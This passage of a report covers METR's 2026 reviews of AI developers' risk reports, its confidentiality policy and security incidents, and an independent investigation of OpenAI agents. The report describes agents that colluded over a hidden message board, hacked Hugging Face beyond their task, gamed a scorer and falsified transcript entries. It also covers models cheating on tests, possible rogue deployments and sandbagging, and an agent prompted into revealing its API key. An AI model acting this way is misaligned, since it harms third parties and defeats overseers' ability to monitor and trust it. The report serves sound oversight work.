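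METR had some evidence of its own that Anthropic's tests were missing misbehaviour. While measuring time horizons, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against five for the previous model, Opus 4.5. METR warned that it had not used identical methods for the two models, so the comparison is rough. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. Cheating on a programming task is far less serious than plotting a catastrophe, but a test that misses small misbehaviour may also miss worse.

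METR dropped some of its objections because of information Anthropic gave it privately. For example, METR had questioned why the new model refused less often to help with AI safety research. It withdrew the question after Anthropic explained the cause. Readers learn that METR accepted the explanation, but not what it was.

Anthropic privately told METR that one of its own experiments, which tested whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected mistakes.

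The report had five redactions. Anthropic said that four protected its intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic cited public safety for the fifth, and METR thought it should have cited operational security too. METR also thought that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one redacted passage with little downside. These small complaints show that METR checked Anthropic's reasons against the redacted text.

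METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published the facts it shared with METR only in private correspondence. This leaves a large gap in any review of redactions, because such a review does not cover awkward facts that a company leaves out of its report entirely.

Between the February and March reviews, METR removed two significant issues, six minor ones and another that private correspondence had already largely settled, and it listed them all. It also made smaller changes that readers can find only by comparing the texts. For example, in February METR wrote that the changes in scale and training since Opus 4.5 "are significant enough" to prevent it from taking much reassurance from the older model's behaviour. In March, it changed the wording to "plausibly significant enough".

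Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review, a right METR hoped to remove from later agreements. But METR could say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. Anthropic did not use its veto. Its check of the text before publication led METR to reword one minor issue to reveal less about the differences between the two models, and METR said the lost detail was not important to its main conclusions.

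### The survey of 16 employees

METR next reviewed one section of Anthropic's broader risk report dated February 2026. Anthropic argued there that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The company treated AI research as an early warning for other fields. Opus 4.6 now did too well on most of Anthropic's tests for them to show its limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees.

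METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew on a new confidential document from Anthropic that contained the survey questions, details of how the company had followed up on the answers, an internal review, and some results from its monitoring for faster AI progress. METR also reused material from its March work: five redacted passages, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

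The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer offered was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the survey would have looked unanimous even if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write their own percentage.

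The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees could see that Anthropic would use the results to decide whether the model had reached a threshold in its safety policy. The crucial question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic also followed up only with employees whose answers implied higher risk. METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had received only summaries of those conversations.

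People are also poor judges of how much AI affects their work. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools were making them faster. Those programmers overrated AI, whereas the greater concern with Anthropic's survey was that employees might have underrated it. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to base a claim about catastrophe on the impressions of 16 people.

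METR objected to the argument as well as the survey. AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic also gave no explicit argument that dangerous automation would show up in AI research before other fields. METR thought this was probably true, but did not look into it deeply because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

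The confidential details also revealed a mistake. Five employees had at first given answers suggesting that the model could already replace a junior researcher or was likely to soon. Anthropic reported that, after it followed up, no participant believed the model met the threshold. In March, METR had repeated that all five had changed their answers. It now learned that one of them had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted this person as a no.

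METR again wrote two reviews. The original covered the report as it stood on 27 April, and the updated one allowed for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. In the updated review, METR dropped a significant issue, the miscounted answer, and a minor one, Anthropic's failure to mention that the survey asked about only "modest" software improvements. METR then had no complaints about how Anthropic presented its evidence, but it had the same objections to the reasoning and still found the evidence inadequate. METR recommended that people read the original review.

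Despite all this, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating any important field of research. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed.

Nobody can use months of public experience to judge a model that is unreleased or that a company keeps for its own staff. Anthropic's argument did not cover its more capable Claude Mythos Preview, so METR's agreement did not apply to that model. If Anthropic had made an equally weak case for an unreleased model, METR would have needed much more information. METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 report, published that November, also raised the problem of what to tell the public when the evidence is redacted.

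### A ladder of verification

The evidence in these reviews ranges from a company's unsupported statements to experiments that METR ran itself. The table lists it from easiest to fake to hardest.

| Kind of evidence | Where METR used it | What a deceptive developer could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Checklists for GPT-5 and for Anthropic's pilot report | Almost anything that outsiders cannot observe |
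| Document | Unredacted text and internal reviews from Anthropic, in all three reviews | Documents it withheld, and facts that nobody wrote down |
| Staff answer | One interview in October 2025; over two dozen written answers in March 2026, reused in May | Facts known only to people METR did not ask |
| Raw data | GPT-5's chain of thought; sample data for the October 2025 review | Records it left out or altered |
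| Own experiment | Tests of GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 | A stronger version of the model, or training to do badly on tests |

The GPT-5 evaluation relied mostly on METR's own experiments, supported by OpenAI's statements. The October 2025 review relied mainly on Anthropic's documents and answers, plus some raw data. In March 2026 METR added its own findings about cheating. In May it used documents and staff answers to criticise Anthropic's argument, but needed experiments and public experience to decide whether the argument's conclusion was true.

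Several checklist items concern what the developer knows, and the answers can be true but misleading, because a company that has never looked for a problem can honestly say that it knows of none. METR partly deals with this in its item about playing dumb, where it asks the developer to confirm that it ran suitable monitoring. Letting employees read the answers also helps, because a company that wants to lie then has to worry about everyone who knows the truth.

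Documents are more convincing if someone wrote them for another purpose before METR asked for them, as with Anthropic's earlier evidence about the danger threshold. A risk report is weaker evidence, even without redactions, because its writers know outsiders will read it. A dishonest company could also hand over accurate memos while withholding others.

Employees can be honestly mistaken, particularly about another team's work. A company could also restrict a damaging fact to a few people and offer METR interviews with everyone else. Permission to approach people who have not volunteered makes such concealment harder, but METR still has to know whom to approach.

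Raw data lets a reviewer find things the company missed, provided the company hands over the right data. In early 2026 Anthropic scanned its training tasks for any that encouraged a model to seek power, and the scan failed on 4% of them. Anthropic had people check that these tasks looked no more worrying than the rest, which largely reassured METR. Still, a company could use a gap like this to hide a dangerous training task.

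METR's own experiments are the hardest evidence to fake, but the developer usually runs the model on its own computers. The developer could connect METR to a weaker version, or train the model to do badly when it recognises one of METR's tests, which METR expected models like GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to manage fairly easily. After release, METR can test the version that customers use, so substituting a weaker one is riskier for the developer. METR still has to rely on the developer to say whether its staff have a stronger model.

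## February to August 2026: guarding four companies' secrets and reporting on them

In February 2026 METR began assessing Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for what it later published as the *Frontier Risk Report*. The four companies compete, so METR had to keep each one's secrets from the other three as well as from the public. It then had to publish something useful about companies whose help it would need again.

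### METR's confidentiality policy

METR described its confidentiality policy the same month. The policy's six levels cover METR's funding, policy work and relationships with companies, as well as the models it tests. Staff label Slack channels and documents with their confidentiality level so that nobody has to remember it.

The strictest rules are for unreleased models. Only the researchers doing an evaluation know when METR will test the model and which company made it. They use the model's animal codename for the company too, as in "playful-panda lab", so someone who overhears them in a café learns only that METR is testing something.

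METR also makes a secret copy of its agent and analysis code for each evaluation, which only the people working on that evaluation can open. The original code is more widely available, so changing it to test a model could reveal something about the model to other colleagues. These project silos limit what a hacker or a dishonest employee could take. They probably also make mistakes harder to catch, because fewer colleagues see the work.

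Besides putting new staff through mock questioning, METR gives them standard replies and warns them about easy mistakes, such as putting sensitive information in the title of a calendar event, which appears on the screen outside the meeting room. Staff report possible lapses in a dedicated Slack channel. METR logs and reviews slips and near misses, and praises people who handle secrets carefully. This should encourage staff to report their mistakes, but METR doesn't say how many slips are in the log, so outsiders can't tell how often the policy fails.

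### How a denial or a bet can reveal a secret

METR tells staff not to confirm even that the group lacks access to a model. Suppose a journalist hears that METR is testing an unreleased model and asks an employee about four developers. If the employee truthfully says no to three and declines to comment on the fourth, the journalist learns whose model it is. The employee therefore has to decline to comment on all four. Staff also have to do this when METR has no secret access at all, since a sudden change in their answers would be a clue.

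Betting on prediction markets, which METR also warns against, creates a similar problem. People on these markets trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price is a public estimate of the event's probability. Suppose the price implies a 30% chance that a company will release a model by the end of June, and a METR employee who knows the release date buys contracts until it implies 60%. Everyone watching the market now has a reason to expect the release, even though the employee hasn't told anyone about it.

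### Comments about companies

METR's general rule is that staff should base any comments about AI companies entirely on public evidence and make clear that they are doing so. They may, for example, repeat a METR finding that one company's model did better than another's on tests of autonomy.

The policy discourages sweeping claims about what companies can or can't do. Such claims are risky because they cover models the public hasn't seen. If a METR employee says no company has a model capable of some task, listeners will assume the employee has checked. And if staff made such statements whenever they were true, listeners could infer from their silence that some company did have such a model.

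The rule also protects companies that cooperate. Without it, if a company showed METR an embarrassing test result, METR's staff might mention it in a panel discussion. A rival that had shown METR nothing would not face that risk.

This leaves the public less informed. For example, a legislator might say at a hearing that AI agents are years away from completing a week's programming on their own, when a METR employee in the room has just watched an unreleased model do it. The employee could accurately cite published results and explain that they are using only public evidence, but the legislator would still have an out-of-date picture of the technology. METR could publish an official correction, but that takes time and, if the correction depends on a company's secret, requires the company's permission.

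### The stolen key

METR's secrets can also escape through its computers. In an account of two security incidents, METR (2026) divided the data it handles into four broad categories:

- **Published data**, such as evaluation results on its website.
- **Generic model access**, which includes unpublished results from public models and the keys to those models.
- **Sensitive model access**, which includes results from private models, hidden chains of thought, and the keys to private models or to models without their usual safeguards.
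- **Highly sensitive information**, such as a model's training process or release date, or an incident inside a company.

METR keeps sensitive models and company secrets behind internal barriers, and makes public models easier for its researchers to use. The first incident involved an API key for public models. An API key is a string of characters that identifies an account to a model provider, and anyone who has it can use the account.

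In March 2026 a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that held one of these keys. The researcher had deliberately put the server on the public internet, behind a Google login. But the app was "vibe-coded" (an AI wrote much of the code), and a flaw silently disabled the login. Anyone could access the server for several days.

METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for words related to AI agents. After finding the server, the attacker prompted an agent to reveal its key. The attacker also set up a way to get back into the server, and over three weeks used about $600,000 worth of model credits that the developer had given METR for free.

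METR didn't notice for several reasons. Its evaluations often use enormous amounts of computing, and staff were used to seeing strange error messages when testing unreleased models. Its usage dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that the provider was rejecting for exceeding its limits. METR also wasn't paying for the credits, so no budget limited its spending, and it had no way to set a limit on that key. A group paying for its own usage would probably have noticed sooner.

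Weeks earlier, METR had described security measures that included approved devices and a list of permitted software. These did little to protect a key on a researcher's personal server. METR also had a SOC 2 Type I certificate. The audit for that certificate examines the design of an organisation's controls on a particular date and doesn't test whether staff follow them over the following months.

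METR cut off the researcher's access, replaced the exposed keys, wiped the researcher's laptop and told the developer. METR has since tightened its rules about putting its keys or data on outside machines, and researchers now need a security review before making an app public.

### The May attacks and the exposed query tool

In early May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses, tried logging in with stolen passwords, and sent deceptive messages to staff. While it investigated, METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its staff's access to sensitive data.

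In a separate incident around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database query tool on its public website for viewing transcripts. The tool normally returned only public data, but a bug made unpublished evaluation results accessible. The database was supposed to contain only results from non-sensitive models, but METR had mistakenly included some data from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR took the tool offline and paid a reward.

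The hackers had briefly probed this tool during their wider campaign, before METR knew about the attack. METR then took it down with its other services but put it back online a few days later without noticing the bug. The hackers didn't return to it.

METR believes that nobody took sensitive information in either incident. To take any, the hackers would have had to find the bug, work out which transcripts were sensitive and download them without causing a single error message, which METR considers highly unlikely. This is a good argument, but it depends on METR's records of what the hackers did. METR later expanded its logging of database queries, so its records from May may have been incomplete.

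METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public apps from its internal systems, so that a mistake in one cannot expose the other. It published its account at the end of August, after showing it to several of the AI companies it works with and making minor wording changes in response.

### What OpenAI expects of outside evaluators

METR also ran an initial scan of its evaluations and found no evidence that the agents it was testing had hacked anyone. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had reached the public internet during two other evaluators' tests of their hacking abilities and done things the testers hadn't authorised.

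One evaluator, the UK's AI Security Institute, had asked agents to break into a simulated network and had given them internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. It told them which systems to attack but didn't explain how they could use the open internet. The institute identified 19 incidents, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that the other company's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside internet services. Institute staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. They told OpenAI on 3 August.

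The other evaluator, the security company Irregular, had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The name of an invented target happened to match that of a real website, and a model broke into the website.

OpenAI responded by announcing a review of its approach to outside testing. It would examine how it identifies risky evaluations, agrees on their scope, and decides whether to allow internet access or weaker safeguards. The review would also cover what OpenAI expects of evaluators, including how they isolate and monitor models, protect login details, decide when to stop a test, and report incidents.

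Three days later, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it would give its testing partners "recommended security controls" for higher-risk work. It had just concluded that it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI did not list the controls, call them mandatory or say what would happen to a partner that ignored them.

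OpenAI has good reason to want higher standards. The thief who took METR's key got expensive access to models that anyone could pay to use, whereas someone who stole a key to an unreleased model with its safeguards removed could do far more damage. But a developer that sets the security rules could use them to keep out an evaluator it dislikes. Publishing the requirements would make that harder, because the evaluator could show that it met them.

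Some precautions also have drawbacks. The AI Security Institute could have prevented its incidents by cutting off internet access, but that would have made its test less like a real attack. METR can afford a security lead and outside consultants, which a nonprofit with five employees probably can't.

### How METR assessed four companies

When the May attacks began, METR was about two weeks from publishing its *Frontier Risk Report*. It had already received confidential information from four leading AI companies, so a successful break-in could have been far more serious than the loss of some free credits.

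METR designed the exercise to assess companies and to be repeated periodically. Most outside evaluations cover one model around its public release. That timing is poor for studying agents that a company uses internally, since it may rely on a model for months before releasing it, or never release it.

As METR describes it, the process had five steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its best internal models, with their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about them. The assessment covered the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026.
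2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote a public report on the industry, which the companies saw a week ahead but could not block. METR made small corrections and added some information in response to their comments.
5. METR published the report on 19 May, according to METR's *Featured Research*.

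The order of the steps gave METR some protection. The companies approved the release of particular facts before METR had written the public report, so they couldn't read its argument first and then withhold facts that supported the parts they disliked. They could probably guess much of the argument from the private reports, though.

METR organised its evidence under means, motive and opportunity, asking what harmful things agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It used six benchmarks, four of them its own, to study the agents' abilities, along with eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. For motive, it examined misbehaviour in its own tests and in published reports, as well as incidents that companies had told it about privately.

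METR's access was particularly useful for studying the agents' reasoning. A company can catch a misbehaving agent by reading its chain of thought only if the agent has to write down its important thoughts. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), information about the models' architecture showed that none of the companies' best models could do long step-by-step reasoning without writing it out. Outsiders would have struggled to establish this by talking to the models. METR also relied on the companies' statements, which are weaker evidence, that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

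A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing how well the company monitored its own agents.

METR mainly assessed whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to find or shut down. It expected this to change substantially in the coming months. The report came out nine weeks after the assessment period ended, so the reassuring finding was already somewhat old when the public read it.

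### Leaving without anyone knowing

METR acknowledged that it hadn't designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability", and it listed several limits. One was that a company could drop out unannounced at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information, even after METR had written the private report about it.

Suppose a fifth company had joined, learned privately from METR that its agents could easily turn off their own monitoring, and then left. METR would have published an accurate report about the other four, and readers would have concluded that the industry was safer than it is. There is no sign that this happened, but under these terms there would be none even if it had.

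METR can't easily solve this by announcing that nobody left. If it made that announcement after one assessment and stayed silent after the next, people would guess that a company had dropped out, by the same reasoning as in the journalist's trick with the four developers.

The option to leave silently may affect the report even if every company stays. When METR and a company disagree about disclosing an awkward fact, both know that the company can withdraw without harming its reputation. METR would then lose everything it had hoped to publish from that company's private information, so it has a reason to leave that fact out.

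METR had worked under nearly the opposite terms in March, when Anthropic could veto the review of its sabotage report but could not hide that the review was under way. METR could combine the better parts of both arrangements by naming the companies at the start and giving none of them a veto, though fewer companies might then agree to take part.

The companies had a reasonable case for wanting the option to withdraw. They were sharing secrets in a process nobody had tried before, and a company might have left over a security dispute or a lack of staff time. If its departure had been public, many people would have assumed it had something to hide.

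### Missing details and missing comparisons

METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A detail that fails that test can still affect how seriously readers take a problem. For example, a company's agents might delete records of their own mistakes on 11 occasions, and the company might let METR say only that agents "sometimes concealed errors". METR's conclusion about the agents' motives might be the same with either wording, so it might not mention the redaction, but readers would probably worry much more if they knew about the 11 deletions.

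Redactions can also make METR's evidence look weaker than it was, since some of the missing details supported its key claims. A sceptic who finds one of those claims poorly supported can't tell whether the evidence was weak or a company had redacted the strongest part. The companies could also have METR anonymise a fact. Reporting a failure "at one company" leaves all four under mild suspicion and puts little pressure on the one responsible.

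METR sometimes left out weak and marginal claims that were unflattering to a company. This is normal editorial caution if it treated flattering claims the same way, but METR doesn't say whether it did. If it cut only the unflattering ones, the company would look better than the evidence justifies. METR also judged relevance by the question about rogue deployments, and a regulator with a different question might have wanted to see some of what it cut.

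Finally, METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It reported, for example, that the monitoring systems it studied caught many cases of harmful behaviour but were of "variable quality". Readers would want to know whose were worst, because if three companies monitor their agents well and the fourth hardly does so at all, the fourth may account for most of the danger. A general statement about the industry hides that and gives the fourth company little reason to improve.

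Comparing the companies could have been unfair, however, because one that gave METR detailed records of its agents' misbehaviour might have looked worse than one that kept poor records or shared less. If METR had ranked the companies on that basis, each would have had a reason to share as little as possible next time. Ranking their internal models would also have revealed to competitors which company was ahead.

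### Why METR accepted these terms

METR says its work depends on strong working relationships with the companies, and that this influenced its decision to offer silent exit. A reader who commented on METR's summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems right for this exercise, since no company had to join and METR can't assess an internal model unless the company gives it access.

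METR also thought it had made progress. The companies gave it more direct access and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations, though OpenAI's staff still had to approve the text of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation the following month.

In its later update for supporters, METR wrote that the access had let it set limits on the risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects". This may be a fair description of the technical evidence, since METR no longer had to guess what the companies' internal models could do. But a donor who read only the update would not learn about silent exit or the missing claims.

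METR stands by its conclusions despite these limits. The omissions probably made the companies look better on the whole, so readers have more reason to trust the report's bad news than its good news. They can be fairly confident that agents might have started a small rogue deployment, because METR said so even though it wanted to stay on good terms with the companies. The claim that agents couldn't have made such a deployment robust deserves a little more doubt, although it has some independent support. METR found agents much weaker at stealth and strategic judgement than at ordinary programming.

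METR tentatively planned to run a similar assessment in late 2026. It called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor and the public, but did not commit to ending silent exit.

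## July to December 2026: outside investigations of AI agent incidents

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* considered what agents inside AI companies might do without permission. Two months after publishing it, METR was investigating the actions of some of OpenAI's agents.

In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. By one estimate, 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. Many of the agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but these agents discovered they could leave each other messages in a store of software packages they all used. About 1,200 agents joined this improvised message board. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 of them were attacking Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the test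 was scored. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, at least a week passed before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

### METR's proposal

On 28 July, METR called on AI companies to keep systematic records of AI agent incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. It proposed that independent researchers lead these investigations or at least review them closely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* alone had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

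The Decoder lists the questions METR wanted investigators to answer. They include:

- Which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards switched on?
- How did the agents' reasoning change during the incident?
- Did the agents try to deceive people, or collude with each other?
- Would they have done something worse in different circumstances?
- Did particular training runs encourage the behaviour, and did it appear suddenly?
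- Would the company's planned fixes reliably deal with the cause?

To answer these questions, investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or use the agents' test environments, interview staff, and search the training data with AI classifiers.

These kinds of access have different uses. A transcript shows what an agent did on one occasion. Investigators could rerun the model with one detail changed, such as telling it that its task is impossible, to find out whether it would still have attacked. The training data might show that the company had unintentionally rewarded similar behaviour months earlier. METR also suggested removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changed, which would probably be the slowest and most expensive check.

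METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. It said a narrower one could give the public some basic facts sooner.

### Seven questions

OpenAI agreed to a narrower investigation the next day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI, which were roughly these:

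1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or plan to release them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the main things they did, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their misbehaviour?

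OpenAI requested the last question. The question was fair because an agent given an impossible task has more reason to look for a way around the rules, but the answer could also put some of the blame on the test.

Much of what METR had proposed was outside the investigation's scope. The investigators would not examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also would not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

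OpenAI also set the period covered, from 26 June to 13 July. It said a model first gained administrator access to the package store on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. This period left out some serious events that OpenAI itself reported. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they broke into more of the company's systems after 13 July.

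### How the investigators found out what was missing

The investigators were at OpenAI from the evening of 29 July to the night of 31 July. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial reconstruction of the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI gave them about 200 further transcripts and the full board, which arrived late on the last day. In their draft of 1 August, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

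OpenAI invited the outside investigators back. On 3 August they asked for a much broader set of data, but offered to carry on without it if they could describe the gaps clearly. OpenAI chose that option, saying that the full set would take substantially longer to collect.

On their second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators began tracing messages on the board to the agents that wrote them. If they had every relevant transcript, they should have been able to trace any message. They picked 100 messages at random, of which 15 were about the attack on Hugging Face, and could trace only three of those. They concluded that their roughly 285 transcripts contained a minority of the relevant activity, and said so in their next draft. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity. It then collected more transcripts and invited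 the investigators back.

On 15 and 16 August, OpenAI gave the investigators 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. The transcripts were selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main board, so nobody at OpenAI had to judge which were relevant. The investigators now had about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files. They took another random sample of 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them. They matched six more to agents in the set that had probably written them, and could not trace the last one.

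Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. Some transcripts were incomplete, so the set contained a little over 90% of all activity on the board.

The new data also corrected mistakes. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It turned out to be the name of an agent, usually one coordinating hundreds of others. On the third visit, they also learned that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts.

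In the OpenAI investigation, the messages and the transcripts recorded many of the same events, so the investigators could use one to find gaps in the other. METR had no comparable check when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, and the investigators could not search its systems themselves. OpenAI could in principle have removed an agent's messages along with its transcript, though other agents' replies might still have revealed the removal. There is no sign that OpenAI tried this.

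The check starts with messages on the main board, so it misses any agent that communicated only elsewhere. The investigators searched the transcripts for other channels and found several, but these seemed to carry only a small share of the relevant communication.

The investigators also had to consider whether the agents had tampered with the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified entries. All the falsified entries they found were obvious, small-scale tests, but more careful falsification would have been harder to notice. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access that might have let them edit it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board much, but could not rule it out.

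### Relying on an OpenAI model

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), far too much for three people to read, so the investigators had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. OpenAI provided roughly $400,000 of free credits for this, which could create a conflict of interest. It also raised the limit on how fast they could use the model, from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third.

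The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators found this work hard to check. One agent left out a large amount of data when making an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to favour the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then had a second analysis agent review the case. It suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the behaviour.

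GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators used for their analysis, had also taken part in the attack. About 5% of the agents involved ran on it. The investigators did not catch it lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of its mistakes, but that without AI they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had.

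A second model might have caught some of these errors. Sending OpenAI's transcripts to a rival's servers would have created a confidentiality problem, but the investigators could perhaps have run an open-weight model on OpenAI's computers.

The other 95% or so of the agents ran on a model that was not available at all. OpenAI described it as a "highly-persistent internal model" for research and had not intended to release it. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model, and said its own researchers could not use it either.

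It was sensible to lock away a model that had just helped to hack another company, but the investigators then couldn't test their explanations by putting the model in a similar situation. Supervised tests on an isolated computer might have been safe enough, though OpenAI would have had to be more careful about the isolation than it was in July.

### What they found

The investigators found that the attack was a large joint effort. Some agents handed out assignments, and others gave up their own chance of completing a task to get information for the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in.

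Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real person for access to data. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

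Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents were more interested in how the test was scored than in stealing its answers, the motive The Decoder had reported in July. The agents wanted to understand the scoring because they wrongly believed the scorer would reject a correct answer if they had obtained it the wrong way. An analysis agent examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. It judged that about 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these judgements carefully, and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

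The evidence is weaker on how rarely the agents tried to deceive people than on how many took part. The agents wrote a great deal about fooling the automated scorer and getting past automated security checks, but very little about hiding from people. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on searches by a model that had described clearly deceptive behaviour too favourably.

### What OpenAI could remove

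OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could publicly describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. It also commented on the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and the investigators made changes in response.

The private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public report to 30 excerpts to protect its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets to distinguish them from the agents' own words.

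A paraphrase is weaker evidence than a quotation, particularly here, because the agents wrote in a clipped style that the investigators sometimes struggled to understand. If a phrase could mean either "get permission" or "get access", the investigators would have to choose one, and readers could not check their choice. The investigators left out at least one excerpt because they were not sure enough of its meaning to paraphrase it.

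OpenAI also removed some numbers, parts of the investigators' methods, and details of how it had trained and used the main model. The report includes a chart of when the agents' computing environments restarted, with a warning that the investigators may have rounded the figures in a way they chose not to explain. Such a warning is better than none, but outside researchers still can't safely reuse the numbers.

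The investigators wrote in their redaction summary that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they had noted it. They could say this with some confidence because they had written the unredacted version.

### The proposal and the access OpenAI gave

The table compares METR's proposal with what the investigators received.

| METR's proposal | What OpenAI allowed |
|---|---|
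| Run all the models involved | Partly. The investigators could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| See complete transcripts or use the test environments | Mostly. They had nearly complete transcripts for the main message board and the agreed dates, but only by the third visit |
| Interview staff | Yes. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth |
| Search training data | No. How the behaviour arose in training was out of scope |
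| Establish what the agents did and how they reasoned | Yes, for the agreed dates |
| Find out whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances | No |
| Judge whether the planned fixes would work | No |
| Take weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, with four weeks from agreement to publication |

OpenAI shared the most evidence about what the agents did, and gave the investigators little they could use to study why its models behaved that way. This suited a quick first investigation, but that investigation would be a poor substitute for the full one if OpenAI never allowed a full one.

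### Was the investigation independent?

Some critics said online that the report was not independent. They thought three investigators were too few and objected to OpenAI choosing the dates and controlling the redactions. One argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. The investigators relied on OpenAI's goodwill for their data and credits, and would need it again to investigate a future incident.

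Another critic said the investigators should have publicly withdrawn when they realised that important events fell outside the agreed dates. OpenAI had already announced that it would work with METR, so withdrawing would have been embarrassing. Others wanted something closer to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes without needing an airline's permission.

Wijk and colleagues had disclosed most of these limitations themselves. They defended their work by pointing to OpenAI's willingness to answer questions and share more data, and called the exercise "an excellent precedent". They stood by their findings but acknowledged that worry about discouraging future invitations had influenced the text.

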